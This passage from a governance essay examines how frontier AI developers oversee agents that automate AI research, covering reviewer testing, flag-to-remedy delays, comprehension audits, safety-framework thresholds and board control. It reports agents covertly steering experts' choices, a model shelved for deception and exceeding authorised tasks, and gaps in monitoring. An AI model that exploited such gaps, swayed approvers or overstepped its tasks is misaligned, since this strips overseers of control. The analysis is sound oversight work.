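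Reviewers who suspect a test probably pay closer attention than usual, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, so the results would tend to overstate how well they usually review. Airport screeners are also tempted to be more alert only when they suspect a test. Frequent tests reduce this temptation, because a reviewer who might meet a planted flaw on any day has a reason to stay alert every day. Anthropic would have to be careful not to plant too many flaws, though, because if people read 50 transcripts a week and ten contain planted flaws, a fifth of their attention goes to invented problems.

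Planted flaws are also limited to what the testers can imagine. Chan and colleagues suggest supplementing them by going back over real work and recording what proportion had defects, with separate figures for work that people checked closely and work that they barely checked. A company would then learn how much close checking achieves. It would have to account for people's tendency to check the riskiest work most closely, which can make careful review look less effective than it is.

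### Measuring the time from action to remedy

Recognising a problem achieves little if the agent has already finished its task. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to measure three delays: from the agent's action to when it is flagged, from the flag to human review, and from review to an adequate remedy. They argue that until someone intervenes, the agent is effectively working without human control, even if the company did not intend this.

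In one incident that OpenAI has disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours after that. An instant flag would have saved at most 15 minutes. Most of the delay came after the review began, perhaps because the reviewer had to work out what had happened or find someone with the authority to stop the run. A company that reported only how quickly its monitor raises flags would leave out that part of the delay.

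Anthropic reports that human reviews "almost always happen within a week" of a transcript, and within a few days early in a model's deployment. These times cover the first two delays but not the time needed to fix the problem. A week may be quick enough to spot a bad habit that future training should correct, but it is far too slow to stop an agent in the middle of something harmful, since an agent that runs without a break does 168 hours of work in that time.

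The delays could grow much longer in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff can process 50 trajectories a week:

5,000 / 50 = 100 weeks

The backlog would take nearly two years to clear even if no new cases arrived, and it would never shrink if the usual 50 a week kept coming.

This warning is useful, but its calculation assumes that all 5,000 extra flags are serious enough to need human attention. Anthropic's monitors already raise 100,000 flags a week, so another 5,000 would be an increase of 5%, and at the usual rate the filters would pass only two or three of them to a person. People now read 50 a week, but they may be able to read many more. If each transcript took 20 minutes, about 42 people could read 5,000 in a week. Anthropic has more than 3,500 employees, so it could find 42 if enough of them knew what to look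 for.

A company can prepare for such a surge by training reserve reviewers and deciding in advance who may pause large groups of agents, since one pause could deal with thousands of related flags. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments treat a sudden increase in the delays as a warning, because it would show that human review was under strain.

Companies could also shorten the delays by letting AI agents resolve flags themselves. That would lower the average time even though people would review fewer flags, so Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report those cases separately. Monitors can also block actions in advance, but they generally stop one action at a time, which leaves the agent free to try something else. Blocking more aggressively would probably slow legitimate work.

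An average resolution time would hide the cases that matter most. If a company spends ten minutes on each of 99 flags and 30 days on the hundredth, its median time is ten minutes. Reports would be more informative if companies also published the slowest cases and their severity.

### Approval without understanding

Quick review by attentive people can still fail if they don't understand what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also quote Roon as saying that staff had little choice but to ask one copy of a model to read another's output, though people had still read the code a generation or so earlier. These are personal accounts, but they fit Anthropic's warning about teams that accept changes they don't fully understand.

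People may defer to an agent even when they read its reasoning. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, researchers secretly told AI agents which option to favour, and the people working with them chose that option 86% of the time. Some of those people may have chosen it anyway, so the figure doesn't show how much the agents influenced them. Still, the result gives a company little reason to assume that a person who signs off on an agent's work has judged it independently.

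Not everyone needs to understand every line of code. Programmers rarely read the machine code that a compiler produces when it translates their programs for the computer. Chan and colleagues compare AI agents to higher-level programming languages, which let people build more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend. But while a compiler follows fixed rules that people have tested for years, an agent has to infer part of what its instructions mean, and it may interpret the same instructions differently another time.

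Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to check whether responsible staff understand the work they have accepted. Independent auditors would follow a company's research as it happens and choose a contribution to examine, such as a completed experiment, a change to the training recipe or the addition of a new dataset. Bodkin and colleagues define a contribution by its purpose, so it could include hundreds of code changes and hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results would answer for all of it, however much of it AI did.

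The auditors first study the contribution themselves. They then meet the people responsible, who have to explain it without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. No single person has to know everything, but for each key aspect at least one of them must have adequate understanding. The required depth varies:

| Required understanding | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep | The design, how the implementation behaves, and the process that produced it |
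| Good familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour |

The lowest requirement is a sensible concession. Nobody in the industry can fully explain why a large model behaves as it does, so every team would fail an audit that required such an explanation.

Auditors might ask which pages the data filter discards, how it identifies low-quality pages, and how the team checked this. A team that had read only the agents' summary would probably struggle to answer. Someone preparing for the meeting might therefore look at the discarded pages, even if nobody had thought about medical text before. Bodkin and colleagues expect this kind of benefit, and cite earlier experiments in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked it more carefully.

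If a team failed an audit, it would immediately have to stop developing the contribution, and the company would have to hold any release that depends on it, until the team showed that it understood the work. The team could appeal. If a unit failed repeatedly, it would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to roll back affected releases and add safeguards. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance scheme for frontier AI that makes continued development depend on proof of human understanding in this way.

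Auditing a sample takes less work than auditing everything, and it is likely to catch widespread problems. If teams don't understand 20 of their 100 contributions and auditors examine five at random, the chance of picking at least one of the 20 is about 68%. If there is only one such contribution, the chance is 5%. Auditors could improve those odds by concentrating on work that shapes the next model, such as reward design, but they would need enough expertise to know what to ask. Few people outside the frontier developers have that expertise, and people who work for the developers are not independent of them.

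A team can also understand a piece of work without noticing that it is wrong. For example, it could explain its filter very well and still share the agent's mistaken belief that pages full of numbers are worthless. A comprehension audit would miss that error, but a seeded-flaw test might show that reviewers tend to overlook such errors.

The biggest obstacle to the audits is probably that they would limit how much agent work each person could take responsibility for. An engineer who can master three contributions a month could not safely accept 30. By Amdahl's law, such human steps increasingly limit the overall pace as agents speed up the rest of the work, so if only one company adopted the audits, it would fall behind its rivals. Boris Cherny has described Anthropic as moving in the opposite direction, towards having Claude start most agents and people step in only for exceptions.

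## Safety frameworks and go or no-go decisions

Decisions about whether to train, use or release a new model are still among those exceptions. According to Pistillo and colleagues, they remain with senior people such as chief executives, chief scientists and the officers responsible for safety policy. A company's safety framework sets out what evidence these people need before deciding and what the company must do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

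By December 2025, twelve companies had published a frontier safety framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In most of these frameworks, the company defines a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm. It tests its models against the threshold and adds safeguards when a model reaches it. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

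Automated AI research is one of the dangers these frameworks most often cover, along with biological weapons and cyberattacks. It differs from the other two because a model can speed up or interfere with research before anyone outside the company has used the model. A framework that applied only to public release would miss most of this risk.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its threshold for automated research is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It is also met if the pace of progress doubles, which Cotra thinks has already happened.

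Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

Doubling the rate of progress is harder than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Twice that rate means fitting two normal years into one:

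9 × 9 = 81

If a company's effective scale grew 18-fold in a year instead of 9-fold, the growth figure would double, but the company would be progressing only about 1.3 times as fast.

The two comparisons can also give different results. Suppose new ideas have become so hard to find that progress would have fallen to half its old rate, but AI agents restore it. The company is then progressing twice as fast as it would without agents, but no faster than it used to. Anthropic revised the policy in July to make clear that this case doesn't meet the threshold, because the trend might continue without accelerating. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. But the company would still depend on agents for half its progress, and its staff might understand the work no better than staff at a company that had crossed the threshold.

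Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised this threshold in April and July. Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the definitions have become more specific. The revisions may well be improvements, but Anthropic made them while its models were approaching the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose such changes for the board to approve. The same two people make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, including its judgement about the threshold.

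### What happens when a model crosses it

The policy contains two sets of safeguards for automated research. Anthropic plans to carry out the first set whatever its competitors do. It will run ambitious security projects, test its models' alignment systematically, and keep logs of all critical AI development work so that AI can search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or agents. It will also publish the main findings in a risk report, where it explains how dangerous it thinks its current models are and why, and submit those findings to outside review.

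The second set covers what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. A developer should be able to make a strong argument that neither a state-backed team nor its own employees, including the chief executive, could use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting these standards on its own.

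Anthropic's earlier policies were stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

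Anthropic now promises a delay in two situations. The first is when it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk, or until it lost its lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. Anthropic would then wait until its own safeguards were as good.

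Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic used this case to justify the change, and it is probably the most likely one. METR counted Anthropic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, but that was under version 2.2 of its policy. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, which leaves the decision to its executives. Their judgement may be good, but outsiders can no longer tell from the policy what they would decide.

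### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. In the April 2025 version, AI self-improvement reaches High when a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when a model is a superhuman research scientist, or when a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time a generation took in 2024 and this pace lasts several months.

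The automated "research intern" that OpenAI announced in September 2026 sounds close to High, although High describes a mid-career engineer. It is much further from Critical. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far below OpenAI's fivefold one, even allowing for the thresholds' different starting dates.

Two of the Critical Capability Levels in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework concern machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level when it could do all the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. Google DeepMind doesn't put a number on "substantially", so it has more room than Anthropic to decide whether a model has reached the acceleration level.

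The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with the versions of the other two frameworks that METR examined in December 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Models could replace all research staff, or progress doubles | High: like a skilled assistant for every researcher. Critical: superhuman research, or progress five times as fast | Substantially faster progress, or full automation of any AI research team |
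| Main evidence | Risk report every three to six months, covering tests, behaviour and safeguards | Capability tests and an assessment of safeguards | Early-warning tests, then a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) |
| Result of crossing it | Planned safeguards and, for heavily redacted reports, outside review | High: security controls. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards | Stronger security and a safety case |
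| Who recommends | Internal experts, with comments from other staff | Safety Advisory Group, an internal body | Staff who prepare the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior leadership | A corporate governance body |
| Use inside the company | Covered if the risks significantly exceed those of earlier models | Full safeguards only at Critical | Safety case for large-scale use at the research levels |

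### May the new model do research?

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on a Friday and has no plans to release it. The head of research wants 5,000 agents running on the model by Monday to work on its successor.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August describes the review a model would go through before internal deployment. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. The company's policy also has a separate threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. It applies when such a system could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could influence both the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety.

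The public would hear about the decision later. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. For example, if the agents start work on 1 March and Anthropic reaches that conclusion on 15 March, the analysis is due by 14 April, more than six weeks after the agents started.

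Any model that Anthropic uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" automatically counts as posing greater risks. But Anthropic reports that Claude isn't fully autonomous in any part of the company's research that it has measured, so even using 30,000 supervised agents might not meet this description. Whether the new model needs its own analysis would then depend on how Anthropic judged the model's risks.

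At OpenAI, the answer depends on how staff classify the model's capability for self-improvement. Below High, the framework adds little. At High, OpenAI needs appropriate security during development and the other safeguards before deployment. METR quotes OpenAI's rule that Critical models need safeguards "irrespective of deployment plans", which implies that deployment plans matter at High. The head of research could therefore probably have High agents on Monday if the security was good enough. At Critical, the Safety Advisory Group would have to recommend against using them, and development would stop. OpenAI has since begun to require evidence of alignment throughout training, so its current practice may be stricter than this framework.

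Google DeepMind's framework covers the request more directly. If the model had reached one of the research levels, staff would have to write a safety case for large-scale internal use, and a governance body would have to accept it. Five thousand agents should count as large-scale, but a trial with 50 might not, and a team could expand that trial a little each week without ever making one large request.

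All three frameworks therefore cover internal use to some extent. That is progress since early 2025, when Stix and colleagues wrote that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. They recommended tests for hidden, harmful aims before any internal use, rules on which staff may use a model and for what, and a dedicated board to supervise these decisions. Anthropic's review before internal deployment comes closest to the recommended tests. But internal use still tends to get less scrutiny than release.

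### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

A threshold is useful only if a company has good evidence about whether its models have crossed it. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models. METR reviewed this part of the report, using some unpublished material, and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion.

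METR criticised the staff survey Anthropic relied on, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which is 5% of the result in a poll of 20 people. A more basic fault was that Anthropic had mostly argued that its models couldn't fully automate research, and had overlooked the chance that they might greatly speed it up before reaching that point.

METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. The tests are the better reason, since an AI company might not announce that a model had automated much of its research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, but still judged the support inadequate in an updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

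In August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company's best task-based tests had become too easy to show how capable the models were. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as without AI.

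In its review of the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold for automated research, which serves as an early warning. These two judgments are compatible because the threshold measures what the models can do and how fast research is moving, and a company might double its pace with models that its staff still control.

The disagreement matters because crossing the threshold makes a model "highly capable" under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic must then arrange a full outside review of any risk report it redacts too heavily for readers to judge the conclusions. But this applies only when Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. METR can publish a different opinion, and staff or investors may take it seriously, but that opinion has no effect under the policy. METR's October estimate of the pace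 was almost exactly a doubling, so the result may depend more on who decides than on how the threshold is worded.

Anthropic may since have changed its mind. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, states that Anthropic had activated part of its policy by mid-November. That would fit the company's warning to investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. However, a second-hand summary is weak evidence that Anthropic met it.

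### A shelved model and a delayed one

The most important decisions in 2026 seem to have had little to do with these thresholds. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

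This is good evidence that people at OpenAI can stop the planned release of a model the company has already paid to develop. It is weaker evidence about the Preparedness Framework. The version METR examined tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so a model could fail an alignment test without reaching the High or Critical level in any of them. Withholding a model from customers also doesn't prevent a company from using it for research. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

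Anthropic intervened earlier in the process. On 30 November, its chief executive announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), according to the announcement as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). It said that no incident had prompted the delay, but that it had decided the next generation needed a higher standard than it had reached.

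Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to projects in areas such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

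Under the waiting period, the 5,000 agents in the head of research's request couldn't start capabilities research on Monday, though they might still do safety work. Two weeks is longer than Anthropic's reviewers usually take to read a flagged transcript, so people would have time to notice bad behaviour in early use before the model helped to build its successor. The benefit depends on what Anthropic does in those two weeks. If it made a new model every six months, the wait would take up about 8% of the time between models.

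In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Amodei (2026) writes that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. But he thinks companies now need to slow down enough to develop AI safely. He also hopes rivals will copy responsible practices as they compete for staff and customers who care about such practices.

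Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But the delay can set Anthropic back and still do little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI, unless its rivals slow down too. The benefit could be larger if it prevented the theft of a model or led to a better-aligned one.

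Anthropic's policy would probably not have required the delay. Its promise to hold back when far ahead wouldn't apply if competitors are only a few months behind, because it is hard to argue that none will "soon" have a comparable model. Anthropic's leaders seem to have set the higher standard by their own judgement. On a page last updated on 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still lists the July version of the policy as current, although Amodei hopes to formalise the new steps over time.

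Until then, the people who ordered the delay could shorten it or decide against another. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, raised this problem after earlier slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes were "a good first step", but that the industry also needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". The 2026 decisions show that executives can say no even when it requires a considerable sacrifice, but outsiders still can't predict when they will.

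### Which decisions stay with people

At all these companies, people made the decision. None of the frameworks amounts to a promise that this will continue as AI agents improve. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies publish a list of decisions they will never delegate to agents, however capable the agents become. Their suggestions include:

- starting a costly pretraining run or scaling up an experiment
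- deploying a model inside or outside the company
- weakening the oversight of agents
- using a saved version of a model as the basis for further development
- continuing, delaying or pausing work after a risk assessment
- retiring or replacing a model.

Anthropic is considering "human review and approval of certain decisions", according to its filing for a share listing, but Pistillo and colleagues note that the company hasn't specified which. Existing lists of research tasks don't settle which decisions should need approval. Epoch AI's list includes the decision to commit a lot of computing power to a project, but not the decision to relax monitoring of agents.

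A useful list would need precise limits. If people must approve any run that uses more than a million chip-hours, 20 related runs of 100,000 each could use twice that much without anyone's approval. The company would have to count related runs together, and someone would have to decide which runs are related.

Pistillo and colleagues also suggest that only people should be able to shut down agents and training runs. This makes sense because an agent that could stop any run could also stop a safety test. But the restriction would lengthen the delay between a warning and a response, which was already about two and a half hours in one OpenAI case. A better rule might let automated systems pause a run in an emergency but require a person to approve restarting it. Only people should be able to pause the monitoring itself.

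A published list would also make failures easier to recognise. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to describe every case in which an agent made a decision reserved for humans. Without a list, a company could say it had never reserved that decision.

### Why a signature may not be a judgement

In the earlier invented example of three firms, the head of research approved the new training data every time but knew less about it as agents took over more of the work. This fits a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in a 1997 paper, which Pistillo and colleagues cite, between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority often belongs to whoever has the information, so a list of reserved decisions protects only formal authority.

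Anthropic's August risk report runs to 186 pages and includes Claude's own review of one of the risk assessments. This review may well catch errors that people missed. But Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI can automate research, it may also produce much of the analysis behind risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence. A chief executive who relied on an AI summary to check an AI-written analysis would have little independent basis for deciding whether to approve the report.

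In a trial from Anthropic, people's choices matched their agent's secret preference 86% of the time. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported the trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom? How AI Agents Shape Experts' Research Judgment Calls* (2026), which Pistillo and colleagues cite.

How worrying the result is depends on how many people would have chosen the same option without the agent. Call that share b. If the agents didn't put anyone off the favoured option, the share of the remaining people whom they won over is:

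(0.86 − b) / (1 − b)

If half would have chosen the favoured option anyway, the agents persuaded 72% of the rest, which would mean the agents largely made the decision. If 80% would have chosen it anyway, the agents persuaded 30% of the rest, which would be a more ordinary effect of advice.

The result may not apply directly to a decision about a training run, because an executive can take longer than a trial participant, ask colleagues and demand more tests. But the trial concerned experts' judgements about research, and a chief executive may know less about the details than those experts did. It therefore seems unwise to assume that senior people are less likely to be swayed by a persuasive recommendation.

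Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing approvers much as reviewers are tested, by planting bad proposals. For example, an agent might recommend scaling up a training run even though the attached results show that the small test models became less honest. The test would measure how often the approver overrides such proposals.

The test needs good proposals as well as bad ones, because an approver who rejected everything would get a perfect score if only rejections of bad proposals counted. In the invented results below, each of three approvers sees 20 bad proposals and 80 good ones. Each approver's score is the share of bad proposals they reject minus the share of good ones they reject.

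| Approver | Bad proposals rejected | Good proposals rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 0 |
| Reads the evidence | 15 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 0.70 |

The first two approvers get the same score because neither can tell a good proposal from a bad one. The third makes mistakes but clearly exercises judgement. Approvers should also have to give reasons, since someone might reject the run with the dishonest test models only because it cost too much.

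This kind of test would work best for fairly common decisions, such as whether to scale up an experiment. A company may start only a few large pretraining runs a year, so it couldn't collect 100 real decisions about them. An executive would also probably recognise an invented one. For these decisions, rehearsals with realistic documents would be more practical.

The company could also give some approvers the agents' recommendation with the evidence and others the evidence alone. If the first group approved far more bad proposals, the recommendation would be heavily influencing its decisions. The person who runs such a test shouldn't depend on the approver for their job, which is easy to arrange when the approver is a research manager and much harder when it is the chief executive.

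## What boards, trustees and owners can see and stop

A board of directors is well placed to test a chief executive's judgement because it appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors. Frontier developers have changed this arrangement in several ways, partly to keep investors from deciding how a company handles dangerous models. Each developer has somebody who can replace the people in charge, but far fewer have anyone outside management with a specific power to stop a model.

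### Who can remove whom

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, a form of Delaware company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and shareholders elect the other three in a general vote.

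Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The trust could elect only one of Anthropic's five directors when it began, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It can remove the directors it elects.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the general vote, so they can fill the other three board seats as long as most of them agree. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share lapses if the group that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days. People who buy ordinary shares split the remaining 49.9%, and Anthropic warns them in the filing that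 they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

A single vacancy can deprive the trust of its majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the charter in force before the listing, under which the chief executive breaks ties. In early October, one of the four board seats the trust fills had been empty since May, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The shareholders' three included the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose vote would have settled a split between the two groups. The trustees could have restored the trust's majority by filling the seat.

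The trustees can't stop a training run themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the S-1 denies them authority over day-to-day management or strategy. To stop a run that the chief executive supported, they would have to persuade their four directors, or remove them and elect others. Those directors would then have to order the chief executive to stop the run, and might have to appoint a replacement. These steps might be quick enough to stop a run that lasts months, but probably not to stop 5,000 agents due to start work on Monday.

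The trustees would also have to know about the run. They receive advance notice of some major actions, and loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Neither example covers starting a training run or letting agents choose experiments. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company expects the board to draw on the trustees' expertise, so they may still hear about such things informally.

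The trustees' expertise has changed. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. The four trustees in October 2026 were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national-security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. This seems fair, though choosing directors takes at least as much judgement about people as knowledge of machine learning.

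Shareholders may be able to overrule the trust. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. Employees hold a separate class of shares that votes only on limited matters. The trust chooses most of the board in ordinary times, but the people who work at Anthropic might prevail in an open conflict.

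OpenAI has a more direct veto. Under the structure it adopted in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the public benefit corporation that develops the models. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, including halting a model's release. The committee's chair may observe the corporation's board meetings.

When Delaware's attorney general allowed the restructuring, the attorney general described this power in terms of halting releases. The committee also reviews how OpenAI develops its models, but it is less clear whether the committee could halt a model that OpenAI used only to build a successor. The two boards began with almost the same members, so one was less likely to confront the other. OpenAI's structure could change again if it lists its shares, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects in 2027.

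Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so Alphabet's board has final authority over it. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of shareholder votes. The directors also oversee search, advertising and cloud computing, and would probably hear about a particular training run only if executives thought it was important.

Mark Zuckerberg, who co-founded Meta, controls the company. He is its chief executive, chairs its board and holds a majority of the shareholder votes. Directors can argue with him or resign, but he can replace any of them.

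| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes directors | The trust for four seats; in practice, the founders for three | The OpenAI Foundation | Alphabet's shareholders, with most votes held by Page and Brin | Zuckerberg, through his majority of votes |
| Veto over training or release | The board's general authority over management | The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | The Alphabet board's general authority | The board's general authority, though Zuckerberg can replace the board |
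| Rights to information | Directors, mainly through management; the trust has notice of some major actions | Directors, mainly through management; the committee's chair can observe board meetings | Alphabet's directors, mainly through management | Directors, mainly through management |

Even when a board dismisses a chief executive, the dismissal may not last. In November 2023, the non-profit board that then controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. One of them, Helen Toner, later said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. The directors had formal authority but too little information and almost no support among the staff.

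### Owners without votes

Investors and suppliers can influence a company without electing its directors. After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google held 13.4%, both in non-voting shares. But Google and other suppliers have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

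Anthropic's contracts make it more expensive to hold back a model, because a delayed release reduces income without reducing what the company owes. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 2026, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. Some agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing certain payments could trigger defaults elsewhere (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

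The listing eases this problem for now. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private share sale. That would cover those commitments and leave $46 billion, before other costs and any revenue. The listing also brings in shareholders who may want faster growth. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience as it burns billions of dollars. Mowshowitz, however, calls Anthropic profitable and puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion.

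The S-1 also presents automation as both a plan and a danger. Mowshowitz identifies the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and writes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. LeMagIT headlined its report on the filing *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), or "90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude". But according to Mills's summary, the filing also lists the risk that autonomous work could outpace human reviewers' ability to monitor it. Directors sign such filings and can face legal claims if the filings are misleading, so they have a personal reason to find out how well the reviewers are keeping up.

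### How news reaches a director

In the invented example below, AI agents at a developer have begun to choose most of the experiments in reward design, and nobody is trying to hide this. The example traces how the change is reported up to the board.

| Step | What the next group hears | What it doesn't hear |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' summary to engineers | "We tested 40 reward changes, and three improved the results" | Agents proposed 38 of the 40 |
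| Engineers to management | "Reward design is two weeks ahead of schedule" | Engineers no longer read most of the experiment designs |
| Management to the board's safety committee | "AI leads 26% of our research, and people approve every change" | In reward design, AI leads 80% |
| Committee to the full board | "Automation is rising, but the risk is still low" | The share was 3% at the last meeting but one |

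All of these statements could be true. Each group shortens the account because the next has less time, and it leaves out whatever no longer seems remarkable. Engineers who have spent months choosing from agents' proposals may not think to mention it. A manager whose team is ahead of schedule has little reason to add that nobody reads the designs. If management then asks an agent to draft the committee's papers, AI will have written both the first summary and the last.

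Directors have little time to work out what is missing. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, names the two members of the safety and risk committee on Anthropic's board as of October: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both know how large organisations work, but two part-time directors can't check the output of 30,000 agents. They could still learn a lot by talking to a few engineers without managers present, or by asking who proposed the last ten changes to the reward system.

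### Two meetings in six months

Even a complete account can reach a board too late to act on. By Anthropic's own index, AI-led work at the company rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. A board that meets every three months would have met about twice in that time.

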